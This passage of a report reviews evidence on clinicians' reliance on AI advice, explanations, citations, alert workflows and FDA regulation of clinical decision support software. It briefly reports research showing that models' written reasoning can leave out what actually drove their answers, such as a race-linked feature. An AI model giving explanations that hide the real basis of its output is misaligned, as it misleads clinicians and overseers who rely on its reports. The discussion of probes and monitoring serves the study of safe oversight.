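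Some of that lead probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. That extra case could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the cases where all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. Another analysis kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, and it still favoured the chain of thought.

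Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their results give this little support. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought repeated the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. When the diagnosis was right but the chain of thought contained mistakes, radiologists still gave the same diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound, so they do not seem to have checked the steps very closely. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did worse, repeating a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time.

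A model's written reasoning may also not be worth checking. When Ahsan and Wallace steered models using a feature linked to race, the models' answers changed, but race never appeared in their explanations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that the confidence in a model's reasoning was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was accurate. The researchers inferred that showing physicians such reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, but they did not test this.

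An AI system can also support its answers with citations, which let a physician read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) presents CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

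When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and every physician saw citations, so the experiment cannot show that the citations caused the switching. A plausible-sounding wrong answer could both persuade a physician and make a passage look more supportive than it is.

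*Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (AuntMinnie, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Korean experiment with 10 readers and 100 chest-imaging cases. Better-written rationales were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion and 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, with a persuasive description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted it. More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Training in AI may offer less protection than medical expertise. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had received such training.

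### Why more trust is not always better

Many studies of explanations measure trust instead of accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) summarises a review of ten such studies by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were.

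A rise in trust is good only when the model is right. Suppose the assistant that sorts patients' messages marks the one about swollen lips as routine, and highlights "blood pressure tablets" and "today's dose" as its reasons. It now looks like an ordinary question about medication, and a nurse who finds the highlights convincing is less likely to call. The effect of advice on the number of correct decisions can be written as

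change = aA − bB

Here A is the number of cases where the clinician is initially wrong and the model is right, and a is the share of those cases where the clinician switches to the model's answer. B is the number of cases where the clinician is initially right and the model is wrong, and b is the share of those cases where the clinician gives up the right answer.

In the CORA experiment, physicians corrected 110 of 171 wrong answers (64.3%) and abandoned 17 of 48 right answers that CORA disagreed with (35.4%), a net gain of 93 right answers. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with, which reduced the gain to 87 out of 736.

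An explanation that only makes clinicians more trusting increases both a and b. In this experiment, a was 42.9 points higher and b was 57.2 points higher when a citation appeared to support CORA's answer. If the citations fully caused these differences, they would increase the number of correct answers only where A is more than 57.2/42.9 ≈ 1.3 times as large as B. In the experiment, A was 3.6 times as large as B, so these physicians would have scored higher by trusting CORA more. They kept 61 wrong answers that CORA could have corrected. More trust in the biased models that Jabbour and colleagues used would have done more damage. The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed airway emergency is far worse than an unnecessary phone call.

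This helps explain the mixed results in a larger review. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, while in two others they reduced clinicians' trust in wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for *appropriate trust*, meaning that clinicians accept a model's advice only when it deserves to be accepted.

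Such a count is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight, and a finding of no effect may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. But there are few alternatives. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) call their review of 62 studies, *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a meta-analysis, although they did not calculate an average effect because the tasks and outcomes differed too much.

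The mix of cases also matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, so B was zero and the experiment could not have detected overreliance. The clinician's skill affects A and B too. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated AI advice. Doctors who make more mistakes on their own have more for the model to correct. However, Jackson and colleagues found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

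### Should validation come before explanation?

Before most of these trials, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations of single predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They pointed out that an explanation is itself an approximation, and that a clinician has no way to tell when it is a bad one. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, which could be a patch of infection, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. The clinician will tend to assume that it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. They concluded that developers should first test a model thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and that regulators should not make explanations a condition of use. They thought these methods could still help developers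 and auditors look for patterns across many cases.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019, calling a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it.

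Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply to London in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They largely agree with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable. They argue instead for models that people can understand, for three reasons. First, clinicians may refuse to use an opaque system, in which case patients don't benefit from its accuracy. Second, even if clinicians use the system, patients benefit only if clinicians interpret its output well, so a less accurate model that people use properly could lead to better outcomes. Third, an understandable model may be only slightly less accurate, or no less accurate, particularly with structured data such as laboratory results.

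The trials mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues, who call explanations of single predictions a "false hope". In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw no explanations were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased ones. Adding explanations changed their accuracy by only about 2 points with either kind of model. A hospital would therefore have gained much more from finding the bias in testing and rejecting the model than from adding explanations. But "false hope" is too strong in general, because five of the 13 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues found an improvement. Validation is also not enough, because even a well-tested model makes some mistakes that someone has to notice.

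Hatherley and colleagues are right that an accurate model does not automatically make its users equally accurate. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

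These trials did not test the further claim that understandable models would lead to better outcomes, because the researchers added explanations to a model and did not compare an understandable model with a more accurate opaque one. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, so there is very little evidence about patients' outcomes.

The evidence on whether clinicians would refuse to use an opaque AI system is mixed. The intensive care doctors followed unexplained advice about as much as explained advice, but the experiment showed them the advice directly, and on a busy ward they could ignore it. When Nagendran and colleagues asked how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, trainees averaged 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16. The doctors also considered evidence from randomised trials more important than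 observational evidence, which suggests that good validation might make them more willing to use such a system.

The two positions overlap, since both sides could approve of the readable pneumonia model that exposed the asthma pattern. Ghassemi and colleagues could see it as a check for developers, and Hatherley and colleagues could see it as an understandable model that gives up little or no accuracy.

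### Would mechanistic methods do better?

None of these experiments tested a probe, an SAE or steering, and there seems to be no published trial of how such methods affect clinicians' decisions. In the closest work, people judge a method's output. For example, two raters compared replies for Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but they were not deciding how to treat a patient. *MedSAE* (2025) used a language model to name features in a chest X-ray model, such as "Right upper lobe consolidation with possible cavitation", and says that medical experts still need to check the clinical relevance and safety of the results.

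The findings about how people react to explanations probably also apply to explanations from interpretability research. If a screen showed the nurse that the feature "recently started a medicine" was active, she would have much the same reasons to believe or doubt it as she would a highlighted phrase. A more faithful explanation would not necessarily help her. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations already pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but clinicians still followed the biased predictions.

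*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied a model trained on patients' records and found that only 21% of SAE features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random starting point. Two SAEs trained on the same data could therefore give a doctor different explanations of the same prediction.

The objection that explanations are only approximations applies less to mechanistic work that changes a model's internals and confirms the effect. Such work can also be useful without giving clinicians anything to interpret. Developers can use it to find faults before release, and a hospital could use a probe to flag doubtful answers. The closest evidence on flags comes from studies that displayed how certain a model was. In one that Jackson and colleagues describe, displaying certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians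 did worse when the model appeared highly certain. Staff might similarly assume that an unflagged answer is safe.

A trial could test this with the message-sorting assistant. One group of nurses would work without it, a second would see its answers, and a third would see its answers with flags from a probe. A fourth group would see the answers with the same number of flags placed at random, because any flag might help just by making nurses look twice. Researchers would need about 330 decisions involving wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 25% in the share of wrong answers that nurses accept. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. The comparable part of the CORA experiment was based on 48 such decisions.

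## How does a model's warning become an action in a hospital?

A model's warning leads to action only if it reaches someone with the time and authority to act on it. Workflow designers arrange this, and field studies suggest that their choices strongly affect whether clinicians respond. It is much less certain that patients then do better. None of the systems in these studies used a probe, but the probe that Basu and colleagues propose for flagging dangerous messages would depend on the same arrangements.

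Suppose a clinic adds such a probe to the assistant that sorts patients' messages, and the probe flags the message about swollen lips. A workflow designer has to decide who sees the flag. A receptionist might see it soonest but could not judge it, and a doctor may be with patients until noon. If it goes to a nurse, the designer must decide whether it interrupts her or waits in a list, and whether she can send the patient to hospital without a doctor's agreement. The designer also needs a plan for when nobody responds. If the nurse has not opened the message within 15 minutes, for example, the software could pass it to the duty doctor, and after closing time it could send the message straight to an out-of-hours service.

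### Choosing the threshold

Somebody also has to choose the probe's cut-off. If one setting gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the probe screens 1,000 messages a day, the value of its alerts depends heavily on prevalence, the share of messages that describe a real hazard.

| | 6% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards among 1,000 messages | 60 | 10 |
| Hazards flagged | 54 | 9 |
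| Hazards missed | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 47 | about 50 |
| Total alerts | 101 | about 59 |
| Share of alerts that are real hazards | 53% | 15% |

Hazards made up 36% of the cases on which Basu and colleagues tested their probe, but only 6% of the real patient messages in that set. In a clinic whose patients write mostly about appointments and repeat prescriptions, the share could easily be nearer 1%. At that rate, more than five in six of the nurse's alerts would be false alarms.

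The clinic could choose a stricter cut-off, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. At 1% prevalence, this would produce only 28 alerts, 8 of them for real hazards. To decide between the two settings, the designer can work out how many extra false alarms the clinic would accept for each extra hazard it catches:

extra false alarms per extra hazard = (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁) / p(s₂ − s₁)

Here p is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the stricter and looser settings, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-alarm rates (1 minus specificity). For each additional hazard it finds, the looser setting adds about 5 unnecessary calls at 6% prevalence and about 30 at 1%. It is worth using if missing a hazard is worse than making that many unnecessary calls. Most clinicians would probably make 30 calls to find one patient whose airway is closing, but not to find one who will soon need a refill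 of skin cream.

Staffing can reverse this choice. Suppose the nurses can handle 40 alerts a day. With the stricter setting, they get through all 28 alerts and find 8 hazards. With the looser setting, they receive 59 alerts, and if they work in order of arrival and stop at 40, they will reach only about 6 of the 9 flagged hazards. The clinic could employ another nurse, or it could sort the alerts by score so that the nurses see the most likely hazards first and find at least 8.

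Researchers who want a clinic to use their probe should report its sensitivity and specificity at cut-offs that flag no more messages than the clinic's staff could review. The clinic should measure how often what the probe is meant to detect appears in its own messages.

### Who receives the warning

When Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, it considered who would receive the warnings together with the risk threshold for sending them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's introduction in November 2018. Earlier warning systems had worn staff out with alarms without improving outcomes, so the clinicians on the team sent the new warnings to rapid response nurses, who help with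 deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The clinicians agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and took this into account when setting the threshold. For three months before the launch, the system ran on live data without alerting front-line staff, while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold.

After the launch, the nurse on duty phoned an emergency doctor about every patient who met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk of it, about 21 patients a day. Only the doctor could confirm that a patient needed treatment, and the nurse then checked that staff had carried it out. At first, she reported missing treatments to a senior nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team soon had her call the patient's own nurse instead.

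Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight of the nurses for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. A doctor resuscitating someone might be out of reach for an hour or two. One nurse said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with doctors who did not know her. Some doctors worried at first that they could be sued if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. One doctor described the phone calls as "completely disruptive to workflow".

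The nurses found ways around some of these problems. They read the patient's chart before they called and mentioned what they had found, to show that they weren't just reading out a score. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) also describes the emotional labour these conversations took. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call such efforts repair work and note that it is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that budgets only for software will not pay for this work. Duke's staff, not counting trainees, spent about 8,000 hours on the project.

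The team gave interpretability a low priority because sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. This left Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, without a good answer when doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

One doctor noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. The model's inputs included tests that doctors order when they already suspect an infection, because these had improved its performance in development. Some warnings may therefore have reflected what the doctor already suspected. Feature attribution might have shown how much weight the model gave to blood cultures, but it took someone who worked in the department to recognize that such warnings came too late to be useful.

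Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patient outcomes improved. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits the system with improving treatment, but the percentages it cites date from before the system's launch.

### When the model gives no answer

A workflow also needs a route for patients whom the model cannot assess. Google learned this in Thailand when it tested a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading, but the system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

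Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Google's developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs, but the nurses often worked quickly in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

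The team responded by changing the rule so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede says this reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work, but gives no figures. Google could have trained the model to cope with blurred images instead, but that would have taken longer, and some photographs would still have been unreadable.

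### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had a tool that gave good advice, but clinicians often did not ask for it. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the notes of a visit to one of OpenAI's language models and returns advice. Clinicians had to press a button to use it. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that they did so in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended not to use the tool when a case looked familiar, so it would not help those who were confident but mistaken.

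Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to check every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the new version. A green tick means the software has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

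The team had to adjust the software several times. An early version checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so the team made the check run whenever the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis. Incomplete histories had triggered too many red warnings, so the team relaxed the threshold for them but kept red for missing vital signs. After the launch, the team watched clinicians at work, found that replies were arriving too slowly to be useful, and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

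To see whether clinicians were acting on the warnings, Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. It also measured this in a comparison group, where the software, AI Consult, ran without displaying anything. At the start, the share was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. Managers and respected colleagues then coached the clinicians who could see the warnings and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. The share in that group fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

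Physicians who did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult then looked for errors in a sample of the records. The table shows how much rarer errors were in the AI Consult group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

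Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that coaching helps. But the intervals overlap, and the coaching came at about the same time as faster software and better prompts. By then, the clinicians also had a month's practice. The physicians saw only the written records, so some of the improvement could be in note-taking. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same chain, which enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned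 the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans.

The trial also shows that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A more accurate model would not have solved this problem. Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to use the tool.

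*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with workflow design, clinicians' involvement and links to the electronic record than with the algorithm's performance alone. However, only 8 of the 20 studies that reported an evaluation had tested a system live or prospectively.

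### Why findings on an isolated model may not transfer

Hospitals also change what goes into a model, for example by adding guidelines or the patient's record to the prompt. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes by giving 34 language models RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form, under six conditions. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could lead to serious harm if someone acted on them. The researchers counted a dangerous error as confident if the model kept giving much the same answer when they repeated the question.

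| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reference articles from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
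| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family (such as Llama or Qwen) for only 8%. But the clinicians who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, which nobody in a hospital would. Removing the two conditions that used these explanations eliminates about 96% of the variation between conditions, judging by the averages in the table. Among the four conditions that a hospital could reproduce, the choice of model family probably matters more than the condition.

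The results are still a reason not to test a model on its own. The multi-step search made the models more accurate on average than no search, but confident dangerous errors became more common in 18 models and less common in 14. A developer who had studied one of these models without the search could not have known whether adding it would make such errors more or less common.

A probe could have the same problem. If researchers train it on activations from patients' messages alone, and the hospital then adds each patient's record to the prompt, the activations will change and the old cut-off may produce a different number of alerts. Wind and colleagues did not test probes, so this is only a possibility, but the hospital could check for it by first running the probe silently in its own system, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch.

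A hospital also could not rely on the models' confidence to decide which answers a clinician should check. With no added text, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 80%, so a rule that sent clinicians only the answers below that level would have missed most of these errors.

### Should a clinician check every output?

The alternative is to have a clinician review everything, known as having a *clinician in the loop*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, according to the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026). It is appealing because clinicians often have information about the patient that the model lacks.

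Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. They imagine a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they have to justify the decision in writing and reassure the patient, and could be liable if the tool is right.

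Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes a similar criticism. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his proposals. For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, developers would have to show that their systems work with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would audit random samples of the output. Such systems could also serve places with few specialists, where clinician oversight is hardest to provide.

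The experiments on overreliance support the critics, because clinicians often accepted wrong advice even when they had an explanation to check. Evidence from Thailand also shows that a human check can be weaker than the system it is meant to safeguard. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine sites, where specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. Screening could therefore have been worse if specialists had been able to cancel the system's referrals. If they could only add referrals, they would never cause a missed case, but there would be more false alarms.

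Price's proposal is well suited to grading eye photographs, a narrow task with a fairly clear right answer. It is harder to apply to a tool such as AI Consult, which gives advice on almost any complaint and depends on what the clinician has written down. The panel in the Kenyan trial judged 4.2% of AI Consult's red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so somebody has to be able to reject them.

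Random audits are also a poor way to find rare errors. In the example with 1% prevalence, the probe misses one hazard in every 1,000 messages. Auditors would have to read about 2,800 unflagged messages to have a 95% chance of finding one miss. They would probably learn more by starting with patients who went to hospital soon after sending a message and checking whether the probe had flagged the message.

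The clinic could still give its nurse the kind of limited job that Price recommends. She would read the 59 flagged messages and decide whom to call, and she could overrule any flag. She would not be expected to reread the other 941 for anything the probe had missed. The clinic and its supplier would have to take responsibility for those.

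## What do medical regulators ask developers to show?

Medical regulators mostly ask developers to show that a product is safe and works as claimed for a stated use. No device rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires developers to examine a model's internals. But some rules call for information that helps clinicians interpret an output or review the reasons for it. This is probably why people often say regulators "mandate interpretability".

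### How intended use makes software a device

US law treats AI as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, as the think tank Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing.

A language model that the rules do not cover on its own can therefore be covered as part of a product. A company that sells a general-purpose model does not become a device manufacturer just because a nurse asks the model about a swollen lip. If a second company builds that model into an assistant and sells it to clinics for finding urgent messages, the assistant has a medical purpose. The second company then has to show that the assistant is safe, even though another company trained the model. The rules would probably not cover an assistant that only forwarded billing questions to the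 billing office.

The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the example of UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. A language model handles UpDoc's conversation with the user, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a model that only handles the conversation counts as a regulated use of generative AI.

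### When decision support is exempt

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the US definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on this exemption. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on January 29, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
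2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it is meant for and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient",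 for example by seeing which criteria in a guideline the patient meets.

The law requires only that the professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and developers may use other approaches. Commentators often describe the guidance in stronger terms. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) describes it as emphasising "explainability", and a summary from CITI Program, a training provider, says that transparency "isn't optional" and that the FDA wants clinicians to understand "why". The last claim is reasonable if "why" means the evidence behind a recommendation, but misleading if it means the computation that produced it, because a developer could follow all of the FDA's recommendations without using a probe or an SAE.

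A language model could recommend an urgent call and cite a sound guideline even though something else in the message determined its answer. Ahsan and Wallace found that written explanations can leave out what drove an answer. A nurse could therefore agree with the stated basis without learning what determined the answer. Developers could use interpretability methods to check whether the stated reasons affect the output, but the FDA's recommendations do not include such a check.

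The criteria also determine only whether software is exempt from the device rules, and they do not ban opaque models. If a professional cannot review the basis of the software's recommendations, the software remains a device and the developer has to follow those rules. A good explanation does not guarantee exemption. Software that analyses X-rays, for example, fails the first criterion no matter how well it is explained.

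The FDA also does not exempt software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It warns that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The message-sorting assistant would therefore probably be a device, even if it highlighted the sentence about swollen lips, because its purpose is to find patients who need help at once.

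The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that makes a single recommendation. Previously, only software that offered a list of options could be exempt. Critics argued that this forced developers to invent options when guidelines supported only one, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) by Covington, a law firm that advises device makers. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

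### Guidance on AI-enabled devices

For software that remains a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime and applying to sell them. In the draft, the FDA asks developers to describe the model, its data and its performance, including how well it performs in different groups of patients.

Device makers objected to parts of the FDA's guidance. The agency received 46 comments, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Two trade associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, wanted a comprehensive revision, and AdvaMed warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" to different kinds of AI.

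The FDA put the final version of the guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has since made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. The document was therefore still a draft in October 2026. The final version will contain recommendations rather than binding rules, except where it cites existing law.

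### How much evidence clearance demands

Most AI devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. This standard is much less strict than the one for new drugs. The manufacturer usually has to test the product but does not have to run a trial showing that patients do better.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome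 was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

The trials were also fairly small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup. Three reported results by race or ethnicity and none by language, so a hospital with many patients who speak little English would learn almost nothing from the trials about its own population.

The count probably misses some trials. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, which describe the evidence at the time of clearance, so they could easily have missed trials that began later. They also could not open every summary, and companies may hold unpublished studies. But the count may also include trials that were not prospective, since the review's table classes four of the 34 as retrospective, which may leave 30. Even if the search found only a tenth of the relevant trials, about three-quarters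 of the devices would have none.

An earlier analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reports similar findings. It covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023, 97% of them through 510(k). Randomised trials were reported for only six devices. Data collection methods were reported for 305, and for 252 of these (83%) the developers had used only retrospective data.

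The other devices are not necessarily unsafe or untested. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and it would be unreasonable to demand a trial of death rates for software that only measures a structure on a scan. The study by Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the lack of trials may be typical of medical devices. But a hospital should not take clearance as evidence that a product will improve its patients' health.

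Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, manufacturers run trials that include at least 2,000 patients and measure patient-centred outcomes. That may be too few patients. With 1,000 in each group, a trial would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 5% to 2.5%, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%.

### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

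On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt its ideas. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) invited comments on how to assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards.

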